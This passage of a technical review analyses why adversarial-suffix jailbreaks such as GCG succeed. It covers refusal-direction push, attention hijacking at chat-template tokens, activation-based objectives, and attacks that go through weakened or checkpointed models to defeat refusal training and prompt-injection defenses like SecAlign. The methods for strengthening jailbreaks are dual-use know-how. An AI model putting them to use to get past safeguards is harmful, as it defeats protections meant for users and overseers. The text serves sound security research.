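Every coefficient is statistically significant except refusal connectivity on Llama-3.2. A coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. On Llama 2, raising push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 37, but the fitted chance of success for a typical pair rises only from about 0.06% to 2%. On Qwen, the same increase multiplies the odds by 21 and raises the chance from 3% to 39%.

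In the joint regression, transfer is less likely when refusal connectivity is higher, but connectivity by itself predicted transfer only in Vicuna. The two results are compatible if success depends on how much of the refusal component is left after the suffix, which is connectivity minus push. For example, suppose two requests start with refusal components of 3 and 5. If a suffix reduces both to 1, the starting values don't predict which request will be refused. If it reduces both by 2, they end at 1 and 3, and the second is more likely to be refused.

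Ball and colleagues conclude that requests less aligned with the refusal direction are easier to jailbreak. For models other than Vicuna, the regression supports this only when comparing suffixes with equal push. Even the Vicuna result may arise because Vicuna answers some of the 100 requests without a suffix. The regression must have included those requests to reach 990,000 pairs, so any suffix that didn't disturb the answer would count as a successful transfer.

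The coefficient on orthogonal shift changes even more when the other quantities are added to the regression. Alone, orthogonal shift had a positive coefficient in all four models, but on Llama 2 the coefficient falls from 2.54 to −0.28 in the joint regression. Suffixes that push hard also tend to change much else, so the positive coefficients had mostly reflected the effect of push. Changes orthogonal to the refusal direction may still matter, despite the mixed signs in the table. One particular change might help an attack a great deal while most others garble the reply, and orthogonal shift measures only their combined size.

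The three quantities and their products explain 69% of the variance in Qwen but only 19% in Llama-3.2. Adding separate baselines for requests and suffixes raises the Llama-3.2 figure to 66%, so much depends on features of the particular request and suffix that the three quantities don't capture. Similarity in meaning between a suffix's original request and the new one doesn't account for these features, since it explained at most 4.8% of the variance in any model in a separate regression.

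### Changing the request or the loss

A regression can't show that push causes transfer, so Ball and colleagues tried two interventions. First, they had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and found that versions with a larger refusal component were only slightly harder to jailbreak. The correlation between the change in the component and the change in success rate was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, so the component accounted for 0.6% and 3% of the variation. The test is also imperfect because the instructions let Vicuna recast a request as a hypothetical, which can weaken refusal in other ways.

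In the second intervention, Ball and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards suffix push, and tried six weights for it on 20 requests that Llama-3.2 refuses. They made 100 suffixes per request at each weight and tested each suffix on all 20 requests, which gave 40,000 pairs per weight. Suffixes made with the ordinary loss succeeded on 552 pairs and those made with the best weight on 855, a rise from 1.4% to 2.1%. Four of the six weights did better than the ordinary loss and two did worse. Too much weight on push presumably makes the search optimize less for the target opening.

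Rewarding orthogonal shift instead raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 pairs at the best weight. Those pairs came from only 100 suffixes, each tested on 20 requests, so two unusually strong suffixes could account for the whole gain. The result for push is much more reliable because it uses 2,000 suffixes per weight. It is evidence that push contributes to success, although about 98% of the pairs still failed.

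These results don't measure how hard it is to find a suffix. The regression uses finished suffixes and doesn't include the number of search steps. Its push coefficients for Qwen and Llama 2 are similar, yet a typical suffix is about 50 times as likely to transfer on Qwen. Push helps distinguish suffixes that work from those that don't, but the length of a search depends on how rare strong suffixes are and whether single-token swaps lead to them. Llama 2 could need the same internal change as Qwen and still be much harder to attack if fewer strings produce that change.

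### Attention just before the reply

A suffix can lower the refusal component at the end of the prompt only through attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports where attention carries information from the suffix. Its main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, 741 harmful requests and 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimized for a single request.

The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. The attack almost always failed when they blocked the chat template's tokens just before the reply, but it usually still worked when they blocked the opening words of the reply instead.

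The suffixes do more through the template tokens than make the model open with an agreeable phrase, which is all that GCG optimizes for. The researchers tested this by writing the agreeable opening into the reply themselves and repeating the test. For most suffixes, cutting off the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks.

They also ran the test in reverse, replacing the attention outputs at the template tokens in 300 failed attacks with those from a successful attack on the same request. In most cases this produced a jailbreak, even though the failed prompt was otherwise unchanged.

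To measure how strongly a suffix controls these positions, the researchers used the fact that a layer's attention output is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. If $c$ is the suffix's total contribution at the last template token and $y$ is the whole output, the suffix's dominance is

$$\frac{c\cdot y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

For example, if the suffix contributes $(3,1)$ and all other tokens together contribute $(1,-1)$, the output is $(4,0)$. The suffix's dominance is $12/16=0.75$, and the other tokens account for the remaining 0.25.

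In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20, though this leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The pattern held among attempts that ended in refusal, so dominance isn't just a by-product of compliance.

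Weakening this influence weakens the attacks. The researchers found the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size. They didn't need to know which part of the message was the suffix. On a set of 1,500 GCG prompts per model, the results were:

| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% |
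| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% |

Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The identical starting rates must come from how the researchers assembled the prompts, because GCG suffixes are far more effective on Qwen than on Llama. GCG optimized these suffixes against the unmodified models. A new search against a modified model might find suffixes that work another way, so the drop in attack success doesn't show how much harder the model has become to attack.

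Strengthening the suffix's influence makes it work on more requests. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the suffix raised the share of requests on which an average suffix worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama. The gain on Qwen was small, from 35.1% to 38.6%.

An adversarial string can work without dominating attention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GCG to optimize strings placed before the request. These prefixes succeeded on 35% of requests to Llama 2 7B, where suffixes succeeded on 40%, and on 60% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, where suffixes succeeded on 45%. In successful suffix attacks on Llama 2, the later layers attended more to the adversarial tokens, whereas in successful prefix attacks, attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request.

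The order of the text may explain the difference. A suffix can't alter the request's activations, so it has to compete with them for influence over later tokens. A prefix can change how the model processes the request, so later tokens can attend to the request as usual but receive altered information. Eddoubi and colleagues found that early layers did attend more to the prefixes, which fits this account. But they measured attention from the tokens of the target opening, not contributions at the template tokens, so their results don't directly test the dominance measure.

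### Harm features that survive an attack

A smaller refusal component could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but doesn't refuse. Arditi and colleagues note that a different 2023 paper, led by Andy Zou, found a representation of harmfulness that adversarial suffixes barely changed. Zhao and colleagues later measured harmfulness and refusal separately for suffixes, persuasion and jailbreak templates. Overall, jailbreaks lowered the refusal measure, but the harmfulness measure stayed high for some of them.

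In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for the attention heads behind this split. From about 10,000 attack attempts, they kept 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama-3 8B in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. They took the refusal direction at a middle layer and traced it back through the weights to find how each earlier head contributes to it. They then compared those contributions across harmless requests, refused requests and successful attacks.

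Of the 416 Llama 3 attention heads examined, 80 distinguished harmful from harmless requests and responded much the same under attack. Another 21 contributed less to the refusal direction under attack, and 17 contributed more. Llama 2 showed a similar split. The weakened heads were mostly in the first four layers, and the strengthened ones were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the weakened heads matter by subtracting the refusal signal from the heads' outputs on requests that the models normally refuse. Doing this at eight heads produced harmful answers to 95.0% of requests on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2. Doing the same at about 20 random heads produced harmful answers to 4.0% and 10.2%. However, the method as described doesn't equalize the size of the subtraction between heads, so less may have been subtracted from the random heads. Yin and colleagues say that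 weakening these heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, but that real attacks may also work in other ways.

Their evidence only partly supports the claim that harm features "survive" successful attacks. In Llama 2, the average size of the middle layers' activations along the refusal direction was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 under successful attacks, so 56% remained. In Llama-3, it fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062, so 72% remained. These averages ignore sign, so a head writing strongly against refusal also counts as active.

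The strengthened heads are even weaker evidence. Yin and colleagues attributed each head's activity to individual tokens and found that the increase came from the text of the attack, not from the harmful request. These heads may be reacting to the odd or manipulative wording of a jailbreak. That would be useful for detecting attacks, but it wouldn't show that the model still recognizes what the user asked for. The heads that stayed stable, 80 in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama 2, are better candidates for harm features that survive the attack.

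A detector built from such activations gave mixed results on optimized attacks. It needs no training, and across ten test sets it identified harmful prompts better than the models' own refusals did. On the set that includes GCG attacks, it scored 0.891 on Llama 3, where the model's refusals scored 0.864, but 0.797 on Llama 2, where the refusals scored 0.832. Yin and colleagues pooled GCG with several other kinds of attack when they sorted the heads, so the division into weakened and strengthened heads may not hold for suffixes alone.

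Chua and colleagues found that harm signals can also return after the reply begins. When a role-playing prompt or a reworded request jailbroke Llama-3.1-8B, the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply had high harm and refusal components, resembling those for ordinary harmful text, but the model kept writing. For requests disguised as code, both components recovered only partly. The study did not include GCG, so these results may not hold for suffixes.

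### How well the accounts fit together

The findings on attention and on the refusal direction fit into one sequence. A suffix dominates attention at the template tokens, the heads that normally carry information about harm there write less along the refusal direction, and the model begins to comply. This would explain why one suffix can work on unrelated requests, since dominating attention doesn't depend on what the request says. It also explains how the model can still recognize harm, since a suffix doesn't change the activations at the request's own tokens.

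Each half of this sequence has good support, but there is little evidence linking the two. Ball and colleagues measured the refusal component but not attention. The attention study measured how much suffixes contribute but leaves open how those contributions relate to the refusal direction. Only Arditi and colleagues observed both changes together, using one suffix on a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

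The sequence also leaves much unexplained. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) reports that successful jailbreaks of many kinds lowered a model's harmfulness signal, but the kinds with the largest drops, such as poems, weren't the most successful. For suffixes, the low explained variance on Llama-3.2 also suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

Other concepts may account for some of the remainder. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) took 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and computed a direction for each pair from the difference in mean activations between matched stories. They found that GCG suffixes shift activations along several safety-related directions toward the undesirable opposite. Steering the activations back suppressed harmful replies without making the models refuse harmless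 requests more often.

This could mean that a suffix has to change several things at once, as one would expect if refusal has a complicated geometry. But directions for related concepts often overlap, so a single push away from refusal would show up along many of them. Steering against several shifts together can't distinguish these two explanations. Ball and colleagues' results favor a large shared component, since the push away from refusal predicted transfer in all four models. However, their orthogonal shift discards the information needed to tell whether successful suffixes also share other changes. Removing the refusal component and comparing the directions of the remaining changes across successful suffixes would test this directly.

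## What happens when the search targets the refusal direction

GCG's loss measures how likely the model is to begin its reply agreeably, not whether it goes on to help, which may be why the search is slow. If so, a search that lowers the activations' component along the refusal direction should find jailbreaks easily, because removing that component stops most refusals. If that search is also hard, the more likely obstacle is that changing the prompt gives too little control over the activations.

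### An agreeable opening without a harmful answer

In one GCG run on Gemma 2 2B, the search took about an hour and a half to make the model begin its reply with the target opening, but the model then refused. An agreeable opening makes a harmful continuation more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the model generates the rest of the reply token by token and can still switch to a refusal.

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, ran GCG on 100 requests both with early stopping, which ends the search at the first jailbreak, and without it. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 40% with early stopping and 31% without it. On Llama-3 8B, it was 60% and 10%. Early stopping has a built-in advantage because every suffix along the way counts as another attempt. But if a lower loss reliably meant a better jailbreak, the search would rarely find a working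 suffix and then end on one that fails, as it seems to have done for about half of the requests on Llama-3.

### Five objectives aimed at refusal

The paper that introduced the fast Soft-GCG search also tested objectives based on the refusal direction. Cakar and colleagues kept GCG's method of proposing and testing token swaps but replaced its loss. Their new losses ignore the reply and measure only activations. If $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, the narrowest loss is

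$$\left(h_p^{(14)}\cdot r\right)^2,$$

measured at a single position near the end of the prompt. Layer 14 is where Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure had found the direction. The broadest loss averages the same quantity over all $N$ layers and all $M$ positions:

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\left(h_p^{(\ell)}\cdot r\right)^2.$$

Cakar, Guan and Kehe treat each of their five objectives as a hypothesis about where refusal sits:

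- "Single" lowers the component at one layer and one position.
- "Negative" uses the same place but drops the square, so the search keeps pushing after the component passes zero.
- "Layer" covers every position at layer 14.
- "Token" covers one position at every layer.
- "All" covers every position at every layer.

The square makes zero the goal. A component of −2 adds 4 to the "single" loss, whereas under "negative" it is better than zero.

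For each objective, the researchers ran the search for 200 steps on Llama 2 7B to fit one suffix to many requests. They then tested the suffix on requests not used in the search and judged the responses with a list of refusal phrases and two classifiers, Llama Guard and HarmBench's.

| Method | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
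| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Targeting the refusal direction worked well when success was measured by the absence of refusal phrases. The "all" suffix came within seven points of ablation, and every activation-based objective did at least as well as GCG. But this measure also counted 39% of replies to requests with no suffix as successes, and neither classifier rated any of those replies harmful. According to the HarmBench classifier, the "all" suffix succeeded on 1% of requests and ablation on 62%. The suffixes mostly removed the usual wording of a refusal without producing the harmful answer.

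A likely reason is that none of the five losses depends on whether the model answers the request. A suffix can lower the refusal component by making the prompt resemble a different, harmless one. GCG's target opening restates the request partly to prevent this. Ablation avoids this problem because it leaves the request's text unchanged and removes only one component of the activations.

The best objective also depends on the judge. "All" beats "single" when judged by refusal phrases or Llama Guard, but "single" beats "all" on the HarmBench classifier, 4% to 1%. The results for each suffix method come from only one suffix, so a second run could easily change the order.

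### Three versions and two conclusions

The same three researchers, Kehe, Cakar and Guan, had already drawn the opposite conclusion. Their course paper *Improving GCG* (2025) found that suppressing refusal at one place ("single") worked best. A workshop abstract, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, likewise reports that this works better than suppressing refusal everywhere, and infers that safety representations are "causally localized rather than redundantly distributed". The July 2026 paper uses almost the same sentences to report that suppression everywhere works better and that refusal is distributed.

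| Method | Refusal phrases, 2025 | Refusal phrases, 2026 | HarmBench, 2025 | HarmBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76% | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| Token | 74% | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| Layer | 71% | 81% | 0% | 1% |
| Negative | 82% | 81% | 1% | 3% |
| Single | 82% | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 75% | 91% | 0% | 1% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 98% | 56% | 62% |

"Single" barely changed between the two papers, so the reversal comes from the 16-point rise in "all". At least two things differed. In 2025, the "all" and "token" losses used a separate refusal direction for each layer, while in 2026 they used the layer-14 direction throughout, which is closer to ablation because ablation also uses a single direction. The activation-based suffixes were also fitted to a different set of harmful requests.

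It's unclear whether the new direction caused the reversal. The direction in "token" changed in the same way, but "token" rose by only two points. "Layer" has the same formula in both papers but rose by ten points, which is more than the seven-point lead of "all" over "single" in 2026. A different set of training requests, or luck in a single run, could therefore have produced the reversal.

The HarmBench scores are no more decisive. The score for ablation, which involves no suffix search, rose by six points between the papers, and no suffix in either paper scored above 6% overall. Among the suffixes, "single" scored highest in both papers, but with success rates this low, this only weakly supports the idea that refusal is located in one place.

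### Why an easier search doesn't locate refusal

Even a large and repeatable lead for "all" would not show that refusal is distributed, because a broader objective may simply give the search a richer gradient signal. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their results, but their abstract mentions only distributed refusal as an explanation.

A toy case shows how this could happen. Suppose that refusal depends only on a component $A$, and that a second component $B$ has no effect on the reply. Both start at 3. One token swap lowers $B$ to 2 and leaves $A$ unchanged. A second swap can lower $A$ to 0, but only after the first. The narrow loss, $A^2$, is 9 both before and after the first swap, so the narrow search doesn't favor that swap and stalls. The broad loss, $(A^2+B^2)/2$, falls from 9 to 6.5 and then to 2, so the broad search makes both swaps and succeeds, even though refusal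 depends only on $A$.

The search also controls only part of the "all" objective, because a suffix can't change the activations at the request's own tokens. The search can lower the average by choosing suffix tokens whose own activations have small refusal components, without necessarily changing how the model handles the request.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a similar weakness in a harmful-prompt detector they built for Falcon-Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer but also processes text from left to right. The detector averaged a harm score over the prompt's tokens. A suffix optimized to lower this average cut the detection rate from 100% to zero at the original threshold. The researchers then gave most of the weight in the average to the tokens with the highest harm scores. A new search of 200 rounds failed to lower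 the score, and the detector caught every prompt. The suffix had beaten the first detector by diluting the signal from the request, which it couldn't change.

### Other searches guided by activations

Lin and colleagues got much better results with an objective based on activations. They took the last-layer activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, reduced them to the two dimensions in which they varied most, and found the center of each group. Their version of GCG pushes a request from the harmful center toward the harmless one. They fitted a separate suffix to each of 520 requests and stopped each search at the first success, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. Ordinary GCG had the same stopping rule but was allowed 500 steps, compared with 300 for the new objective.

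| Model | GCG | GCG with the new objective |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.2% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 57.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 62.3% | 80.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.6% | 98.9% |

Higher success in fewer steps is good evidence that the target opening accounts for part of GCG's difficulty. The gain is also much clearer than the one Ball and colleagues found when they added a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss. Lin and colleagues had an easier task than Cakar, Guan and Kehe, who used the same classifier and model but found no activation-based suffix that scored above 4%. Lin and colleagues could tailor each suffix to its request and check for success along the way, whereas Cakar, Guan and Kehe needed suffixes that worked on many unseen requests.

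But moving a request toward the harmless center was not enough to jailbreak the model. On Llama 2 7B, requests without a suffix averaged 85.0 units from that center, measured along the line between the two centers. GCG's successful suffixes reduced the distance to 45.5, while the new objective's unsuccessful suffixes reduced it further, to 32.6. Lin and colleagues warn that pushing too far changes the meaning of the prompt, and they used early stopping to limit this. In one of their examples, the model responded to a request about injuring people with tips for improving estimation skills.

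The benefit also depends on the search algorithm. With AutoDAN, the new objective raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B only from 13.1% to 15.0%, and lowered it on Gemma 7B from 59.8% to 46.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to AutoDAN's reliance on random variation, which gives the objective less influence over the result.

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) tested that influence directly. Their Mechanistic AutoDAN replaces AutoDAN's usual score, the likelihood of a target reply, with the output of a probe that predicts refusal from the activations at one layer, so the search runs only part of the model to score a candidate. It then generates full replies for the best candidates and stops when a language-model judge finds a jailbreak.

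As a control, the researchers reversed the score so that the search favored prompts the probe predicted the model would refuse. On Llama-3.2-3B, with a probe at layer 14, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a probe at layer 1, it fell from 93% to 92%. Reversing the score evidently made little difference. These searches could succeed by testing many reworded prompts, since the judge checked full replies in every round.

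On Qwen-3.6-27B, the choice of layer mattered more. A search guided by a simple linear probe succeeded on 32% of requests with the probe at layer 1, 82% at layer 10 and 73% at layer 32. Ordinary AutoDAN reached 89%, but each round took more than three times as long as with the layer-10 probe. The probes predicted refusal with similar accuracy at most layers, so a probe that predicts refusal accurately doesn't necessarily guide the search well. Collu and colleagues did not reverse the score on this model, although that would have been the more informative test.

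Subspace Rerouting, a 2025 method that Collu and colleagues cite, searches for text that moves activations out of the regions associated with refusal. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on four models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. On Llama-3.2-1B, its suffixes kept the activations pointed away from refusal in later layers, while activations that researchers had steered directly soon drifted back. The comparison is biased toward the suffixes because their search aimed for a stronger shift than the steering applied.

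One variant of the method tries to increase a single attention head's attention to the suffix. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it could produce jailbreaks by targeting nearly any head in the last layers, so success there is not evidence that the targeted head controls refusal. On Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2 2B, the variant worked only with heads that other tests had already linked to safety. A search can therefore help locate refusal if control searches targeting heads not linked to safety fail.

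### A search that accounts for stronger refusal

An attacker might do better by including the model's defenses in the search. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this on Mistral 7B with a defense that adds the refusal direction to the attention outputs while the model replies. Normally, the defense acts only when a detector flags the prompt as harmful.

They first ran ordinary GCG against the undefended model, with 500 steps for each of 100 requests. According to ShieldGemma, a classifier that reads the whole reply, 16% of the attacks succeeded without the defense and 5% with it. They then ran a new search with the defense on throughout, so that it affected both the gradients and the tests of candidate swaps. The new suffixes also succeeded 5% of the time against the permanently active defense. Over three runs with 300 requests in total, the ordinary suffixes succeeded 3.7% of the time and the new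 ones 2.3%. Including the defense in the search gave no measurable advantage against it.

The new suffixes did have an advantage against the detector. They lowered its scores, so when it controlled the defense, the defense acted at fewer layers and the suffixes' success rate over the three runs was 15.3%. In the one run for which both judges' figures are available, the success rate was 44% when judged by Llama Guard and 12% when judged by ShieldGemma. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the higher figure to the agreeable target opening, which can make a judge mistake a refusal for compliance.

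This is only limited evidence about aiming at refusal, because the search's loss was still the likelihood of an agreeable opening, even though it could compute gradients through the strengthened model. A search with a loss based on refusal, or one with more than 500 steps, might have done better. When the defense was always on, the model also refused 69% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 11%. The researchers judged replies of only 64 tokens. When they allowed 256 tokens on Falcon-Mamba, no strength of the defense both stopped handwritten jailbreaks and kept the replies coherent.

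### What separates an edit from a suffix

A suffix can lower the refusal component as much as ablation does and still leave the model in a very different state. Suppose an activation is $(3,4)$ and the refusal direction is $(1,0)$. Ablation moves the activation to $(0,4)$. A suffix that moves it to $(0,9)$ also removes the whole refusal component, but $(0,9)$ is 5 units from the ablated activation, while the original was only 3 units away. If the second coordinate carries information about the request, the suffix may destroy information that ablation preserves.

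Kehe and colleagues measured such distances on Llama 2 7B. Without a suffix, the activations were about 360 units from their ablated versions. Every suffix increased the distance, to between 380 and 430 units, although most reduced the number of refusal phrases.

These figures don't establish the course paper's conclusion that ablation makes a tiny change and the suffixes a much larger one. They measure how far the activations with each suffix are from the ablated state, not how far the suffix moved them from their starting point. A suffix that ended 430 units from the ablated state could have moved the activations by as little as 70. The same table contains cosine similarities slightly above 1, which are impossible, so numerical errors may have affected the distances too.

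*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tests more directly whether text can imitate an internal change. It optimizes suffixes to reproduce the activations of a model steered away from refusal at a chosen strength. The target activations produced the most jailbreaks at strengths between 1.0 and 1.5. The suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B matched their targets well at a strength of 1.0 but less well beyond it, and their success rate fell as the strength increased. The test was small, so the exact turning point is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with a limit on how far a suffix can move a model's activations.

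That limit still allows many jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues' tailored suffixes succeeded on 69.4% of requests to Llama 2 7B, while ablation scored 62% with the same classifier on a different set of requests. The suffix search had up to 300 chances per request, compared with one for ablation, so these scores don't show that text is as powerful as an edit. They do show that much of the gap between 1% and 62% comes from requiring one suffix, found in 200 steps, to work on every request, and that the gap isn't a fixed property of Llama 2.

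A better objective therefore makes the search easier, but the attacker still has to find tokens that lower the refusal component while keeping the model on the harmful request.

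## How attack difficulty grows in the course of safety training

Comparing versions of a single model can show how safety training makes the search for a jailbreak suffix harder. Comparing Llama 2 with Vicuna can't, because they differ in much more than their safety training. Researchers can get these versions by saving copies during training or by gradually undoing a finished model's refusals. They can also attack the versions in order, from weakest to strongest, and start each search from the suffix that worked on the previous version.

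### Letting the weights vary

GCG treats the model as fixed and the loss as a function of the text $x$ alone. Wang and colleagues write the loss as $F(p,x)$, where $p$ is the model's weights. Gradient descent works well on $p$ because weights can change by any amount. Swapping a token changes $x$ in one large jump, and the gradient ranks these swaps barely better than chance.

The homotopy method first fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests, saving copies as its refusals weaken. It then attacks the weakest copy, where a suffix that jailbreaks the model is easy to find. That suffix becomes the starting point for an attack on a less weakened copy, and so on back to the original model. If the final attack succeeds, the result is an ordinary jailbreak of the unmodified model.

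Each version of the model has its own set of working suffixes,

$$S_p=\{x : F(p,x)\le a\},$$

where $a$ is a loss low enough to count as success. A small change in the weights changes the loss of each suffix only slightly, so neighboring versions have mostly the same working suffixes. The method also relies on a less certain assumption, that when a suffix stops working, another one that works is only a few swaps away.

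In a toy case, suffixes lie on a line at the integers, and each swap moves the search one place. The loss is 0 if a suffix works and 1 if it doesn't.

| Version | Working suffixes | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0, 1, 2 | stays at 0 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Third | 2, 3, 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Fourth | 3, 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Original | 4 | 3 to 4 |

When a search attacks the original starting from suffix 0, the loss is 1 on both sides, so it doesn't indicate which way to move. A search through the weakened versions never needs more than one swap at a time. Suffix 4 worked on the original from the start, and the weakened versions only helped the search reach it.

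### Results on Llama 2 and Llama-3

Wang and colleagues tested the homotopy method on the same 200 requests as GCG, using random swaps instead of gradients. After 1,000 steps, it succeeded on 99.5% of the requests on Llama 2 7B and 76.5% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 63.5% and 59.0% for GCG. Random swaps on the original model alone had done worse than GCG. Adding the gradient to the homotopy method made almost no difference (99.0% and 77.5%), so good starting points largely made up for not having a gradient.

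The method did little to help AutoDAN, whose success rate rose by seven percentage points on Llama 2 and fell by five on Llama 3. Wang and colleagues attribute AutoDAN's weakness on Llama 3 to a lack of variety in its prompts, which better starting points may not fix.

Versions closer to the original model were consistently harder to attack, as one would expect if difficulty grows with the strength of refusal. Longer paths also worked better than shorter ones. For each model, Wang and colleagues took 25 requests on which GCG had failed but the full path had succeeded, and tried a shorter path that started from a less weakened copy. It solved 13 of the 25 on Llama 2 and 6 on Llama-3. A second GCG run might also have solved a few, so these counts slightly overstate the shorter path's contribution.

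On such hard requests, the suffixes found for weakened copies of the model also steadily lowered the loss on the original, before the search targeted it. This is good evidence that searching on the weakened copies first leads toward a solution for the original.

### What the step counts leave out

Attacking hundreds of saved copies in turn would be slow, so Wang and colleagues skip most of them. After each success, they jump about halfway back to the original. If the attack on a copy fails, they usually discard the suffix, try a weaker copy and don't count the failed steps. A success recorded within 1,000 steps may therefore have taken many more. Fine-tuning took only about 20 minutes for all 200 requests together, whereas 1,000 search steps took about an hour for one request. Storing every copy would take about 37 gigabytes.

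The uncounted steps could explain much of the lead on Llama-3. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps raised GCG's success rate there by 14.5 points, so another doubling might nearly close the 17.5-point gap. On Llama 2, the same doubling added 10 points, and the gap is 36 points. At 10 points per doubling, GCG would need about 12,000 steps to catch up, so the uncounted steps are much less likely to explain the lead on Llama 2.

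### Auditing defenses with their own checkpoints

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025), a study from Imperial College London, counted every step in its tests of two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign. Both train a model to resist prompt injections, which is different from refusal training. The main test was whether an attacker could make the model begin its reply with one particular word, so success was easy to judge. The study also used checkpoints, copies of the model saved during the defensive training, so it followed the real course of training instead of an artificial weakening.

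Yang and colleagues attacked 50 prompts for each combination of defense and model. They ran ordinary GCG on the finished model twice, once with 500 steps and once with the same total number of steps as the checkpoint attack.

| Defense and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Through checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3 8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
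| StruQ, Qwen2 1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The paper describes attack success rates rising from near zero to as high as 96% on SecAlign and 100% on StruQ. The near-zero figures come mainly from the defenses' developers, who reported 1% for GCG against SecAlign on Mistral. Yang and colleagues got 18% with the same number of steps, and suspect that the developers' code optimized suffixes for one prompt format and tested them in another. The fairest comparison for that model is therefore between 22% and 96%, which is still a large difference.

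Even the equal-steps comparison is slightly unfair to GCG, because each run ended if its loss stopped improving for 250 steps, and GCG didn't restart. A separate test on SecAlign with Llama-3 allowed random restarts and succeeded on 6% of prompts, but it had only 500 steps in total, enough for two stalled runs at most. Starting GCG from a suffix that had worked on another prompt raised the rate to 16%. Restarts with the full budget might have raised GCG's success rate, though probably not to anywhere near 88%.

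In a test on 20 prompts, the attack succeeded on all of them with about 100 checkpoints, half with 19 and a fifth with five. This fits the idea that the set of working suffixes shifts slowly during training, so checkpoints that are far apart have few working suffixes near each other.

SecAlign's training on Llama-3 lasted about 900 steps, but most of the attack's search took place on checkpoints from steps 10 to 50, when the weights were changing fastest. After that, a working suffix needed few changes to keep working. In a run that the paper plots in detail, GCG made some progress when started from scratch on the earliest checkpoints and almost none on later ones. For this defense, then, most of the difficulty appeared within the first few percent of training. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that versions nearer the original are harder to attack, because a version can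 be very hard to attack from scratch and still need only a small change to a suffix that worked on its neighbor.

### How much survives without the checkpoints

Outside attackers rarely have a developer's checkpoints. Yang and colleagues therefore made substitutes by averaging the undefended weights $p_0$ and the defended weights $p_1$ in varying proportions,

$$p_t=(1-t)\,p_0+t\,p_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

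On SecAlign with Llama-3, an attack through these averaged models succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts (90%), compared with 100% for the real checkpoints. With so few prompts, the true rate for the averaged models could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The attacker still needs both sets of weights.

An attacker who can only send text to a model could use a suffix found on another model. Yang and colleagues used checkpoints of the defended Llama-3 to find a single suffix that worked on 63.9% of test prompts on a related model with a newer version of the defense. A suffix from ordinary GCG worked on none. But suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen also failed completely on that model, so this attack depends on a closely related model whose checkpoints the attacker can get or make.

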